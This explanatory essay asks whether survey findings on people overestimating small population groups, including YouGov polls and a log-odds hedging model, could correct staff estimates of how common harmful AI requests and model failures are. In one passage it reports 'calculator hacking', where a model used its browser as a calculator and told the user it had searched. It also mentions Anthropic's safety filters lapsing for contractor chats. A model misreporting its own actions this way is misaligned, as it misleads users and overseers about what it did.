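# Can survey research on misjudged group sizes correct estimates of how common harmful AI requests are?

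## The question and the terms it needs

Most people overestimate the size of small groups. In January 2022 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens what percentage of American adults are transgender. The average answer was 21%, and the true figure was about 0.6%. Political scientists and sociologists have studied such errors for decades, often calling them innumeracy.

Some of the shares that AI companies measure are also small. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that several categories of sensitive conversation, including those with explicit signs of suicidal planning, each involved at most 0.15% of weekly users. Most of these users were presumably in distress and meant no harm to others, so the figure is not a rate of misuse. But it indicates the range in which rates of misuse may lie,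 well below the 0.6% that YouGov's respondents badly misjudged.

Can we use the error in the survey to estimate how far people who work on AI safety misjudge the share of users who ask for something harmful, or the share of replies in which a model misbehaves? If so, a developer could easily make an employee's estimate more useful by correcting it downward by an amount that survey researchers have already worked out. Whether that correction would be right depends on some distinctions that are easy to blur, starting with what each percentage is a share of.

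### Shares of what

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of a population that has a given property. For example, left-handedness has a prevalence of 10 to 12% among US adults. In work on AI, the population often consists of conversations or single messages rather than people.

Deployment traffic means the requests that real users send to a released AI model, together with the model's replies. It includes a student's question to ChatGPT and the answer, but not a trick question that an employee writes to test a model before release.

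A harmful request is one that a stated policy classes as seeking harm or disallowed content, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. Which requests count as harmful therefore depends on the policy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that users talk about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways as well as in dangerous ones, and that the company has to draw lines between them. If a novelist asks how a character might poison a rival, a strict policy would class the request as harmful, but a looser one would not. A change in policy can double or halve the prevalence of harmful requests even if users' requests stay the same.

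A model failure is a reply or action that the developer classes as undesired, whatever the user intended. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser tool as a calculator and presented the action to the user as a search. This can happen when the user's request is harmless. A harmful request can also occur without a model failure, as when a model refuses a request for a bomb recipe, so the two need separate estimates.

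A rate also needs a unit of counting, which is whatever the rate is a share of. OpenAI's figures for possible emotional over-attachment to ChatGPT are 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages. Both describe the same behaviour, but the first is five times the second because a user who shows the signs in a single message counts in full among users, while all of that person's other messages add to the message total. Someone who remembers 0.15% but takes it as a share of messages therefore overestimates that share by a factor of five, even without any psychological bias in judging group sizes.

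The units of published figures on AI misuse differ even more than this. The OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, reports that researchers led by the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid found violations in 58.7% of custom assistants, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose. This figure counts assistants, and one that breaks the rules may have many users or none, so the share of requests that are harmful can't be inferred from it. Other figures are counts rather than shares. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. To turn that into a prevalence, one would have to divide by the number of accounts and exclude bans for reasons other than harmful requests, since Anthropic can also act against accounts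 that break its terms of service or its rules on supported regions.

### Log-odds

Percentage points are a poor ruler for very small shares. Mistaking 0.1% for 1% is an error of 0.9 points, which sounds like nothing, yet it means expecting ten times as many cases as there are. Researchers who study estimates of proportions often use log-odds instead. The odds of a thing are the share of cases where it happens divided by the share where it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

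log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a prevalence of 10%, p is 0.1, the odds are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9, and their natural logarithm is −2.20. The same steps give the other values in the table.

| Prevalence | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |

A share of 50% has log-odds of zero, and the values are symmetric around it, so the log-odds are +2.20 for 90% and −2.20 for 10%. Among small shares, each tenfold drop lowers the log-odds by about 2.3. The proportion for a log-odds value r is e^r / (1 + e^r).

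There is also a psychological reason for using the log-odds scale. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, argue from earlier laboratory work that people probably represent proportions mentally in something like log-odds. If so, to use their example, the difference between a 20% and a 50% chance of a late train should feel about as large as the difference between 20% and 6%, although the first gap is 30 percentage points and the second is 14.

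The YouGov respondents' estimate of 21% is −1.32 in log-odds and the true figure of 0.6% is −5.11, an error of nearly 3.8 units. In percentage points, the error is 20.4. The choice of scale matters for anyone who hopes to reuse that error as a correction. Subtracting 20.4 points from an employee's guess of 5% gives a prevalence below zero, while subtracting in log-odds always gives a prevalence between 0% and 100%, though not necessarily a correct one.

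### Who makes the estimates, and what rests on them

Policy and enforcement staff at the developers write the rules and run the systems that catch violations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers and other automated detection, user reports, and human review. Anthropic's Safeguards Team designs the company's detection and monitoring. A classifier here is a program that scores how likely a text is to fall into a category, and staff must choose the score above which the system labels the text harmful.

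That choice of threshold depends on a belief about prevalence. A classifier might catch every harmful conversation and wrongly flag one harmless conversation in a thousand. If 1% of conversations are harmful, out of 100,000 it flags 1,000 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones, and a company might reasonably block everything it flags. If the prevalence is 0.01%, the same classifier flags 10 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones. Most of the people it blocks would then have done nothing wrong, so staff would probably want a higher threshold or a human check before any action.

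Review staffing follows from the same belief, more directly. Take a service with 10 million conversations a day that wants a person to look at every harmful one, at 200 conversations per reviewer per day. At a prevalence of 1% it needs 500 reviewers, and at 0.1% it needs 50. (These are invented numbers.)

Safety researchers need at least a rough estimate of how common a failure is before they can choose a sensible way to test for it. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses a new model to replay recent conversations before the model's release, and counts the undesired replies. The company does not expect this method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. To find failures that rare, researchers have to write or select difficult prompts that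 provoke them.

Tests built from difficult prompts do not show how common failures are in ordinary use. OpenAI's automated graders scored an updated GPT-5 model as complying with the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide. The remaining 9% is a failure rate on conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to go badly, and the company warns that such error rates do not represent average traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the research paper behind the simulation method, that most evaluations before release give limited evidence of how often undesired behaviour will occur afterwards.

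Outside evaluators, such as academic groups and independent auditors, face the same problem with less to go on, because the developers' traffic is private.

The last decision concerns the risk report, in which a developer states how dangerous it believes its models are. The conclusion is often given in words rather than as a number. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Estimates of how often things go wrong are among the many inputs to such a rating, and readers cannot easily tell which of those estimates came from a count.

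### Guesses and computed rates

YouGov's question, which PolitiFact reproduces, begins "If you had to guess". Respondents had no table to consult, so they based their numbers on what they had seen, heard and remembered. Landy and colleagues divide this process into three stages, in which a person receives information, forms a perception from it, and converts that perception into an explicit answer. Error can enter at any stage, including the last, so an answer of 21% does not prove that the respondent perceives one adult in five as transgender.

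A computed rate, by contrast, comes from logged conversations rather than anyone's memory. Staff have a classifier or a human reader sort the conversations, then divide the number in the category by the total. Errors can come from the classifier's mistakes, a change in the definition of the category, or a sample that leaves some users out. OpenAI cautions that its own prevalence figures may change materially as it refines its definitions and methods, and that even small differences in measurement can shift the result a lot because the events are so rare. These errors are different from the one survey researchers have documented. A classifier may well report too many rare cases, because a small rate of false alarms adds up over millions of harmless conversations, but the survey findings can't be used to estimate the size of that excess.

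The survey findings apply to guesses, and people probably guess a fair amount even where logs exist. A new type of misuse appears before anyone has built a classifier for it, so at first people may have to guess how common it is. An employee who quotes a dashboard from memory months after seeing it is also guessing, though from better information than most people have.

Sometimes the records are missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case from the August risk report. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models to provide training feedback. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the recording of suspicious traffic. Until someone went back to the raw transcripts, any estimate of how often contractors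 had sought help with biological weapons could only be a guess.

Anthropic then used one of its models to screen every message the contractors had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately attack the model to find its weaknesses. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the transcripts from those exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This count is a much better basis for a risk report than an impression, but it doesn't give a clean estimate of prevalence, because the 62 are transcripts, the 133 million are exchanges, and a transcript may contain many exchanges. Contractors also aren't representative of the general public.

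### Calibration

Suppose a bathroom scale reads 2 kg too high. Its owner can correct for this by subtracting 2 kg from every reading, but only because someone once put an object of known weight on the scale, say a 20 kg dumbbell, and saw it read 22 kg. The owner couldn't have found the error from the scale's readings alone.

This is called calibration, and its formal definition has the same two steps. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines it as first establishing how an instrument's readings relate to known standards, then using that relation to obtain results from new readings. (OpenAI uses "rate calibration" more narrowly, to mean how close its forecasts came to the rates it later observed.) The definition specifies that calibration is done "under specified conditions", so a correction may not hold under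 different ones. A scale that reads 2 kg too high with a dumbbell on it may be off by a different amount with a suitcase, and the 2 kg correction would be useless for weighing a letter.

Survey researchers can compare respondents' guesses with true figures that are known, or nearly so. YouGov took its true figures from the Census Bureau, other official statistics and established polls, which are themselves estimates. *New estimate*, published in August 2025 by the Williams Institute, a research centre at the UCLA School of Law, puts the transgender share of US adults at 0.8%. The average guess was 35 times too high measured against 0.6%, and 26 times too high measured against 0.8%. For most purposes, that much uncertainty in the true figure is tolerable. Any correction also requires the guesses to be informative, and they are. A later YouGov article points out that respondents' guesses put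 groups in roughly the right order of size, even where the numbers are off by orders of magnitude.

A true value to check estimates against is much harder to find for harmful requests to AI models than for the sizes of population groups. A developer could compare its employees' guesses with the rate it computes from its logs, but that rate depends on the classifier and policy used to label requests. To measure the classifier's error, someone would have to establish the true number of harmful requests by other means.

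## Who overestimates small groups, and by how much

For population groups, the independent count that a developer lacks already exists, usually in a census.

### How the surveys work

The polling company Gallup asked Americans for "just your best guess" at the percentage of the country that is gay or lesbian, as Gelman (2017) reports in *Americans greatly overestimate percent gay, lesbian in U.S.* In 2022 YouGov asked two samples of 1,000 people similar questions about 43 groups. It accepted any answer from 0% to 100% and didn't require the answers to add up, so someone could put Christians at 80% of adults and Muslims at 40%.

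Other researchers have tried to make the task easier. In *Interplay between social contact and media exposure*, Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026) first had people practise turning fractions into percentages, using apples of different colours, and excluded anyone who couldn't do it. The 866 US respondents in their analysis then estimated the shares of racial groups in their social circle, neighbourhood, city, state and country. In *The Effects of Perceived Neighborhood Immigrant Population Size on Preferences for Redistribution*, Steele and Perkins (2019) gave New Yorkers six options ranging from "none" to "more than half", because earlier studies had shown that people's exact percentages were highly error-prone.

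The true figure has to count what respondents had in mind. Furnham, Arnulf and Robinson (2021), in *Unobtrusive measures of prejudice*, asked 616 people what percentage of British adults "die of cancer". The average answer was 20%, which the researchers compared with a true figure of 0.3%. That figure looks like the share of the population that dies of cancer in a single year. Respondents could easily have taken the question to mean the share who eventually die of it, which is far higher.

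Researchers also score errors in different ways, and the choice affects which group people seem to misjudge most. YouGov's respondents estimated that 27% of US adults are Muslim (the true share is about 1%) and that 41% are Black (about 12%). In percentage points, the error is slightly larger for Black Americans, at 29 against 26. The ratio of the estimate to the true share is far larger for Muslims, at 27 against 3.4. The error in log-odds is also larger for Muslims, at 3.6 against 1.6.

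Eminente and colleagues instead counted how many people overestimated. They classed an answer as an overestimate if it exceeded the census figure by more than a tenth of that figure, so the cut-off was 44% for a group that made up 40% of the population and 5.5% for one that made up 5%. This gives the share of people who guess too high but not how far off they are.

YouGov respondents' median guesses were usually closer to the truth than their mean guesses, probably because a minority of very high answers pulled the means up. Many people also round their answers. The sociologist Emanuel Deutschmann argues that rounding contributes to overestimates of immigration, and found that people who didn't round were fairly accurate as a group. Rounding matters most for tiny groups. If the true share is 0.6%, a respondent who answers in multiples of ten must either say zero or overestimate it by more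 than nine percentage points.

### How large the errors are

Nadeau, Niemi and Levine found in *Innumeracy about minority populations* (1993) that Americans widely overestimated the size of racial minorities. Several later papers draw on the General Social Survey of 2000, a large national survey of US residents. In *Guessing the population composition of the US*, Healy (2015) reports that the survey's median guesses were 60% for white Americans, 30% for Black Americans, 20% for Hispanics, and 10% each for Asian and Jewish Americans. The actual shares were about 12% for Black Americans and 12.5% for Hispanics.

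YouGov's survey covers a wider range of groups. The table shows some of its average guesses.

| Group (US adults) | Average guess | True share |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 27% | 1% |
| Jewish | 30% | 2% |
| Gay or lesbian | 30% | 3% |
| Asian | 29% | 6% |
| Left-handed | 34% | 10–12% |
| Black | 41% | 12% |
| Married | 55% | 51% |
| Christian | 58% | 70% |
| At least a high school degree | 65% | 89% |

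People overestimated the small groups, underestimated the large ones, and came closest for groups of about half the population. The top four rows matter most for estimating a true share from a guess, because the true shares there differ by a factor of six while the guesses all lie between 27% and 30%. Someone who knew only that the average guess was 30% would have little idea whether the true share was 2% or 6%.

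People's guesses do reflect changes in a group's size, at least for somewhat larger groups. Gallup found that Americans' average guess of the Hispanic share of the population rose from 21% in 1990 to 29% about a decade later, while the true share rose from 9% to 12.5%. The average guess was about 2.3 times the true share both times.

That ratio doesn't hold for every group of similar size. In the British survey, vegetarians and smokers each made up about 14% of adults, but respondents guessed 14% for vegetarians and 33% for smokers. They underestimated two fairly small groups, people with a criminal record (15% guessed, 17% true) and people with a registered disability (14% guessed, 18% true). They overestimated the smallest groups, with an average guess of 14% for gay people (2% true) and 13% for people who visit a mosque every week (1% true).

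Errors also vary widely between individuals. *Identity and inequality misperceptions, demographic determinants and efficacy of corrective measures* reports a survey of 3,072 people in Britain and Germany, who overestimated the immigrant share by about 12 percentage points on average. The standard deviation of the error was about 22 points, and Germans' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Subtracting 12 points from every answer would correct the average but leave most individual answers wrong.

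YouGov tried to improve estimates of group sizes in a 2025 experiment with 3,906 Americans. Half first read a short text that turned percentages into numbers of people. For example, it explained that 3% of US adults is about 7.8 million, roughly the population of Washington State. Respondents then estimated the size of five groups: transgender adults, gun owners, college graduates, pet owners and car owners.

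The text lowered the estimates in general. This made them more accurate for transgender people and gun owners, but less accurate for pet owners and car owners, whose numbers people already underestimate. The average error across the five groups grew. Respondents apparently just guessed lower, without learning to judge sizes better. Lowering anyone's guesses across the board has the same weakness, since it helps only where the true share is known to be small.

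### Contact and local surroundings

One explanation for the errors is that people generalise from the people they meet. A 2002 survey of Florida residents, reported in *Homophobic Innumeracy?* (Martinez, Wald and Craig, 2008), found that respondents with gay or lesbian acquaintances gave higher estimates of the gay population. The actual make-up of respondents' local area had relatively little effect on their estimates.

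Wong (2007), in *"Little" and "Big" Pictures in Our Heads*, found something similar for race in the General Social Survey. The best predictor of people's errors about the country was their own estimate of their local community, which predicted more than census figures for the same community.

Some of the correlation between people's local and national estimates could arise because both are guesses, and someone who tends to give high numbers will give them for both. The correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that people project their town onto the nation.

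Eminente and colleagues asked about several geographical levels in one survey and measured contact separately by asking about each respondent's social circle. They added up the separate guesses for groups that aren't white to form a single category, people of colour. The table shows the share of respondents who overestimated the size of that category.

| Area | White respondents | Respondents of colour |
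|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | 37% | 48% |
| City | 37% | 37% |
| State | 52% | 50% |
| United States | 53% | 63% |

Overestimation is therefore more common for the country than for the neighbourhood. Earlier studies support this. In *A Distorted Nation* (2005), Alba, Rumbaut and Marotz found larger overestimates for the nation than for local communities. In *Measuring Immigrant Populations* (2017), Lundmark and Kokkonen found that estimates of local immigrant numbers were more accurate than national studies would suggest. Only about a quarter of the New Yorkers surveyed by Steele and Perkins overestimated the share of non-citizens in their neighbourhood, although the survey's broad answer options would have hidden many smaller errors.

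Some of the gaps in the table are too small to interpret. Eminente and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 for the two-point difference at the state level, but they calculated it by comparing 1,000 resamples of each group. This treats the resamples as new respondents, which can make almost any gap look significant. With 544 white respondents and 322 respondents of colour, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the differences of 10 points for the nation and 11 for the neighbourhood are probably real, but the state difference could easily be chance. These results also concern a much larger group than Muslims or transgender people, since people of colour make up roughly two-fifths of the US population.

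Contact made a difference mostly to estimates for the neighbourhood. Among white respondents with at least one person of colour in their social circle, 39% overestimated for their neighbourhood, compared with 28% of those who had none. For the whole country, the figures were nearly the same, at 52% and 54%. This fits a model in which people use their social circle as a sample only when they think it represents the place in question.

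### News and social media

People have to rely more on what they read and watch when they judge places too large to know first-hand. Eminente and colleagues asked respondents how much of the news they saw was about each racial group. Among white respondents who said more than half was about people of colour, 68% overestimated people of colour's share of the US population, compared with 40% of those who said less than half. This 28-point gap was the widest for any predictor the researchers examined, but it shrank to three points for estimates at the neighbourhood level.

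However, they measured how much coverage respondents remembered, not how much there was. A person's impression of how often a group appears in the news is another guess at a proportion, so it has the same problem as Wong's local estimates.

People who often followed the news were less likely to overestimate. Among white respondents, 49% of those who followed it several times a day overestimated for the country, compared with 64% of those who followed it infrequently. Among respondents of colour, the figures were 61% and 72%. In Martinez and colleagues' Florida data, people who followed politics overestimated the gay population less, according to a blog post about their paper, also titled *Homophobic Innumeracy* (2008). News includes statistics as well as memorable stories, which may be why heavy consumption doesn't simply inflate people's estimates.

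The results for social media are mixed. White respondents who used it several times a day were more likely to overestimate for the country than infrequent users (59% against 43%), but among respondents of colour, frequent users were slightly less likely to do so (65% against 69%). The results for tone of coverage were also inconsistent, as white respondents who saw mostly negative coverage overestimated more often for the country but less often for their neighbourhood. Because the researchers surveyed everyone only once, they can't establish whether news habits cause the errors.

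Herda (2010) had already tested media exposure on a larger scale in *How Many Immigrants?*, using European Social Survey data from 21 countries. He treated overestimates of immigration partly as mistakes in processing information and partly as emotional reactions, and found that each kind of factor was independently associated with the error.

### Perceived threat

The emotional part of Herda's account reflects an older idea, which has some support, that people overestimate the size of groups they fear. In *Miscounting Race*, Gallagher (2003) drew on interviews and focus groups with white Americans and found that a sense of threat contributed to inflated estimates, along with the media, segregation and stereotypes. In a 1995 national poll reported by The Spokesman-Review, the white respondents with the least accurate ideas of minority numbers were the most likely to say that further growth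 in those numbers would be bad for the country.

A correlation like this can't show whether fear raises the estimate or a high estimate causes fear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Outnumbered* describes research on the effect of threat itself, in which Ponce de Leon, Rifkin and Larrick found that people overestimate the presence of groups that seem to threaten their values.

But the pattern often fails to appear where the theory predicts it. Martinez and colleagues found that measures of threat had relatively little impact on estimates of the gay population, and that even belief in a literal reading of the Bible made no real difference. In Gallup data that The Society Pages discusses, liberals were more likely to overestimate that population, although they are presumably less hostile to it on average. Herda (2015), in *Innumeracy in Turkey*, found that Turks overestimated the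 immigrant population by up to 20 points, and that the link with their attitudes was the opposite of the one found in earlier studies.

In YouGov's 2025 experiment, Americans who overestimated the transgender population were, if anything, slightly less likely to favour restrictions on which public bathrooms transgender people can use. Showing respondents the correct figures barely changed their policy views.

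Many people in the 2002 European survey underestimated the number of immigrants or gave no number, and those who gave none tended to have strong negative feelings about immigrants. The average estimate therefore leaves out some of the people to whom the threat theory should apply best.

Left-handed people are even harder for the threat theory to explain. Hardly anyone fears them, yet Americans guess that they make up 34% of adults, about three times the true share, and the British respondents guessed 24% when the true share was 10%. Threat may add to the error for some groups, but large errors occur without it. Kardosh and Sklar (2026) argue in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* that minorities stand out in perception and memory, and they accept that surveys may not show a clear link between a person's error and that person's attitudes.

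### Education

Less educated people usually give higher estimates. Gallup found that the most educated Americans gave the lowest estimates of the gay and lesbian population. Martinez and colleagues found higher estimates in social groups that tend to know less about politics. In Eminente and colleagues' analysis, education and income were the strongest demographic predictors.

Furnham and colleagues found no such pattern. None of their 25 estimates correlated with education at the 1% significance level. Everyone in their sample had finished secondary school and just over half were graduates, so education may have varied too little to reveal an effect. Scores on a short intelligence test did correlate with many of the estimates, most strongly with the estimate of mosque attendance (−0.30).

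Education's effect on the error matters for AI developers because their staff are mostly well educated. If education reduced the error a great deal, a correction based on the general public would lower the staff's guesses too much. The surveys suggest that education reduces the error somewhat, but they don't support a precise figure.

### The respondent's own group

In YouGov's 2022 survey, Black Americans and first-generation immigrants overestimated the size of their own groups more than other respondents did. Black Americans guessed that 52% of US adults are Black, while other respondents guessed 39%. First-generation immigrants put their own share at 40%, and non-immigrants put it at 31%, when the true figure was 14%. Sigelman and Niemi found in 2001 that Black Americans were more likely than white Americans to overestimate the Black population, and Alba, Rumbaut and Marotz found the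 same tendency among Hispanic respondents.

The natural explanation is homophily, the tendency to know people like oneself. Lee, Karimi and colleagues (2017), in *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks*, worked out what happens if people simply treat their contacts as a sample of the population. They define a person's bias as

bias = (group's share among the person's contacts) / (group's share in the population)

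A bias of 1 means the perception is accurate, and anything higher is an overestimate. Suppose a minority makes up a third of the population, and a member of the majority has six contacts. If one of the six belongs to the minority, the bias is (1/6)/(1/3) = 0.5, and the person thinks the minority is half its true size. If four do, the bias is 2.

When people mostly know others like themselves, members of a minority overestimate its size and members of the majority underestimate it. When people mostly know members of the other group, the errors reverse. In both cases, the relative error grows as the minority shrinks. If minority members know only each other, they see a 5% minority as 100% of the population, which is 20 times its true share.

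Lee and colleagues compared the model with a survey of 101 Americans, 99 Germans and 100 South Koreans. They asked respondents how common traits such as smoking were among their contacts and in their country. The results mostly matched the model's predictions, except for small minorities. The model predicts that members of the majority with homophilic networks will underestimate a minority, but they often overestimated small ones. The researchers suggest that people report what they see with some random error. Because guesses can't go below zero, guesses about a tiny group have more room to be too high than too low, so the errors don't cancel out.

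Homophily alone can't explain the general tendency to overestimate. Suppose 10% of people belong to a minority, everyone has the same number of contacts, and 40% of each minority member's contacts also belong to it. Because contacts are mutual, the minority must make up about 6.7% of the majority's contacts. If people guess the minority's size from their own contacts, minority members will guess 40% and everyone else will guess about 6.7% on average. The overall average is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 6.7%, or 10%, which is the minority's true share. This average shifts only if minority members have unusually many or few contacts, or if something other than contact affects the guesses.

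In Healy's comparison of General Social Survey responses, Black respondents overestimated the Black, Asian and Jewish populations by more than white respondents did. Knowing many Black people doesn't explain a high estimate of the number of Jewish people. Some respondents may give higher numbers for minorities in general.

### Differences between people and the error they share

All of these predictors describe which people make larger errors than others. A predictor can do this well and still explain little about why the average error is so large.

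Black respondents' average estimate of the Black share of the population was 13 points higher than everyone else's. Including them raised the overall average only from 39% to 41%, so group membership accounts for about two points of the 29-point average error. Respondents who weren't Black still overestimated the share by about 27 points on average.

The same holds for intelligence in the British survey. Its correlation with estimates of the gay population was −0.18, and those estimates had a standard deviation of 12.7 points. On average, someone one standard deviation above the mean in intelligence would guess about 2.3 points lower than someone at the mean, or 12% instead of 14%. The true figure was 2%. Together, the personal characteristics that Furnham and colleagues studied explained at most 14% of the variation between respondents, which is a different quantity from the average error.

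The same caution applies to Eminente and colleagues' ranking of predictors. They trained eight statistical models to predict which respondents would overestimate, and the exposure variables were among the most useful inputs. One model, for respondents of colour judging their neighbourhoods, did no better than chance. The ranking is good evidence that exposure helps to separate people who overestimate from people who don't, but it doesn't show what the average guess would be if everyone had the same exposure.

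When Discover's *How many minorities are there in the USA* broke down General Social Survey data by demographic group, estimates for minorities were about 15 points too high on average, and the pattern was similar across the groups. A correction for guesses about AI misuse would therefore depend first on this shared error, and an employee's job, education or reading habits could at best adjust it.

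Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate*, analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and found that a general tendency to hedge toward middling values fits the data far better than biases about specific groups. Explanations tied to particular minorities don't easily explain errors this uniform, and people made the same errors when estimating the share of Americans who own a washing machine.

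## Why small proportions are overestimated

Navarro (2025), in *Some notes on probability judgement*, accepts that YouGov's respondents guessed, on average, that 21% of adults are transgender, but argues that nobody believes the share is that high. If so, much of the error must arise when people turn an impression into a number.

Landy and colleagues model how people turn an impression of a proportion into a stated number, a process they call uncertainty-based rescaling. The model applies to any proportion, so it is the obvious place to look for a formula to correct guesses about AI misuse. According to the main rival explanation, the salience account, members of small groups attract attention and stay in memory, so the impression itself is too high.

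### The rescaling model

Suppose someone finds three exceptionally tall trees of an unfamiliar species. The whole species may be that tall, or these three may be unusual. Landy and colleagues use this example to argue that a sensible guess at the species' average height lies between the height of these three trees and the average height of trees in general.

The same reasoning applies to small groups. Cambodian Americans make up about 0.07% of the US population. Someone who has met hardly any might suspect that they have overlooked a few, since most groups they can think of are far larger. They might then guess higher than their experience suggests. Hedging like this makes their answer to this question worse, but it reduces their overall error across many questions, because an extreme impression is often due to chance.

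The model expresses this as a weighted average on the log-odds scale. Let p be the true share, e the person's estimate, and m the typical value, meaning the share they would expect of a group they knew nothing about. The weight g, between 0 and 1, is how much they rely on what they perceive. Then

logit(e) = g × logit(p) + (1 − g) × logit(m)

where logit(x) is the log-odds of x. A person with g = 1 reports exactly what they perceive, and a person with g = 0 ignores it and always answers m. The formula contains the true share, where one might expect the person's perception, because Landy and colleagues wanted to know how wrong a perfectly informed person would be if that person hedged.

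(The papers write γ for g and δ for the typical value. Landy and colleagues treat δ as odds, while Marghetis, Guay and colleagues (2018), in *The psychophysics of society*, define it as log-odds. Here m is an ordinary proportion, which avoids the difference.)

The weight has a basis in probability theory. Suppose a person's impression of the log-odds contains random error with variance s², and the log-odds of groups in general vary around logit(m) with variance t². If both follow a normal distribution, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error has

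g = t² / (t² + s²)

A vague impression has a large s² and therefore a small g. If s² equals the variance of group sizes in general, g is 0.5. *Bias in the Self-Knowledge of Global Communities* (Brower and Landy, 2018) also describes g as the precision of a person's information relative to the precision of their prior expectation.

Brower and Landy set m, the typical value, at 50%. Every group has a complement (if 6% of adults are Asian, 94% are not), so the average over all groups and their complements is exactly 50%. Landy and colleagues note that people may hear more about minorities than about their complements, which would make the typical value lower.

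Taking exponentials of both sides turns the formula into one about odds:

odds(e) = odds(p)^g × odds(m)^(1 − g)

When m is 50%, its odds are 1, so the last factor drops out. With g = 0.5, the estimated odds are the square root of the true odds. For a true share of 1%, the odds are 1/99, or 0.0101. The square root is 0.1005, and 0.1005/1.1005 gives an estimate of 9.1%.

A value of 0.5 for g is reasonable for at least one sample. Marghetis and colleagues' fitted model predicts an average answer of 16.7% for a group of 5.4% and 69.3% for a group of 88%. Solving the formula with these two predictions gives g ≈ 0.50 and m ≈ 41%. The table below uses the simpler m = 50%, so its values are illustrative. With m = 41%, the estimate for a true share of 1% would be 7.8% instead of 9.1%. The weights of 0.32 and 0.80 are the lowest and highest of the four people whose individual answers Marghetis and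 colleagues plot.

| True share | Estimate if g = 0.32 | Estimate if g = 0.5 | Estimate if g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 25% | 15% |
| 1% | 19% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.15% | 11% | 3.7% | 0.55% |
| 0.01% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.06% |

The relative error grows quickly as the true share shrinks. At g = 0.5, the estimate is 2.5 times too high when the true share is 10%, 9 times too high at 1%, 25 times at 0.15% and 99 times at 0.01%. No single factor, such as ten, can therefore describe how much people overestimate small groups over the whole range.

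Differences between people matter about as much. If the true share is 0.15%, the person with g = 0.32 would say 11% and the person with g = 0.8 would say 0.55%, a twentyfold difference, even though both perceive the share correctly.

The mean of those two answers is 5.8%, but a single person with a weight halfway between theirs would answer only 2.6%. Average guesses therefore mostly reflect the least certain people. Landy and colleagues acknowledge that their formula describes individuals and that averaging several such curves usually doesn't produce another of the same kind.

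### Tests on survey data

Landy and colleagues first applied the model to two large surveys. In a 2014 poll by the research company Ipsos MORI, 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated the proportions of Muslims, immigrants, unemployed people and other groups in their own country's population. In the European Social Survey, 38,339 people in 20 countries estimated the share of residents born abroad.

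The researchers compared the average answers with the true shares, and then with the answers a perfectly informed person would give if they hedged. They used the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. In the second comparison, the error fell from 17 percentage points to 6 for the Ipsos poll and from 9 to 5 for the European survey.

Some improvement was inevitable, because Landy and colleagues fitted g and m to the same answers. But two adjustable numbers can't easily account for so large a drop across the 98 national averages in the Ipsos poll, so those averages seem to follow a common curve. The European survey is a weaker test, since it covered only one kind of group and a narrow range of true shares.

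A good fit also doesn't show what causes the curve. Landy and colleagues mention several other psychological models that predict the same general pattern, and they don't argue that theirs is the best.

People in every country of the Ipsos poll overestimated the share of immigrants, in some cases by a factor of eight. Yet most of these guesses were lower than Landy and colleagues' model predicts for groups of that size. Landy and colleagues infer that any effect specific to immigration may lower estimates, perhaps because many people have no immigrants in their social circles. But this assumes that people are as uncertain about immigration as about the other topics. If they know more about it, they would hedge less and guess lower without any bias.

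The link between threat and overestimation is ambiguous in the same way. People who feel threatened by minorities might guess high because of prejudice, or because they are less certain and hedge more.

#### Individual answers

Marghetis and colleagues tested the model on individuals. They recruited 400 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to estimate the sizes of 24 groups. They encouraged people to use decimals, which should have reduced the rounding that distorts estimates of tiny groups. On average, respondents overestimated all 14 groups that made up less than half the population and underestimated all ten that made up more than half. The model reduced the error by more than half, although having a separate weight and typical value for each person made this easier.

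The most useful survey items are the ones that seem pointless to ask. Respondents guessed on average that 90.1% of Americans are aged 94 or under, when the true figure is 99.9%. Their guess implies that almost one American in ten is 95 or older. They also guessed that 84.5% of homeowners have full indoor plumbing, when 99.5% do. Hedging easily explains these errors, which are unlikely to come from meeting too many 95-year-olds or hearing too much about homes without full plumbing.

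Guay and colleagues found the same errors for other items with no political content, including the share of Americans who hold a valid passport. They conclude that hedging explains much of the systematic error, so other causes may also contribute.

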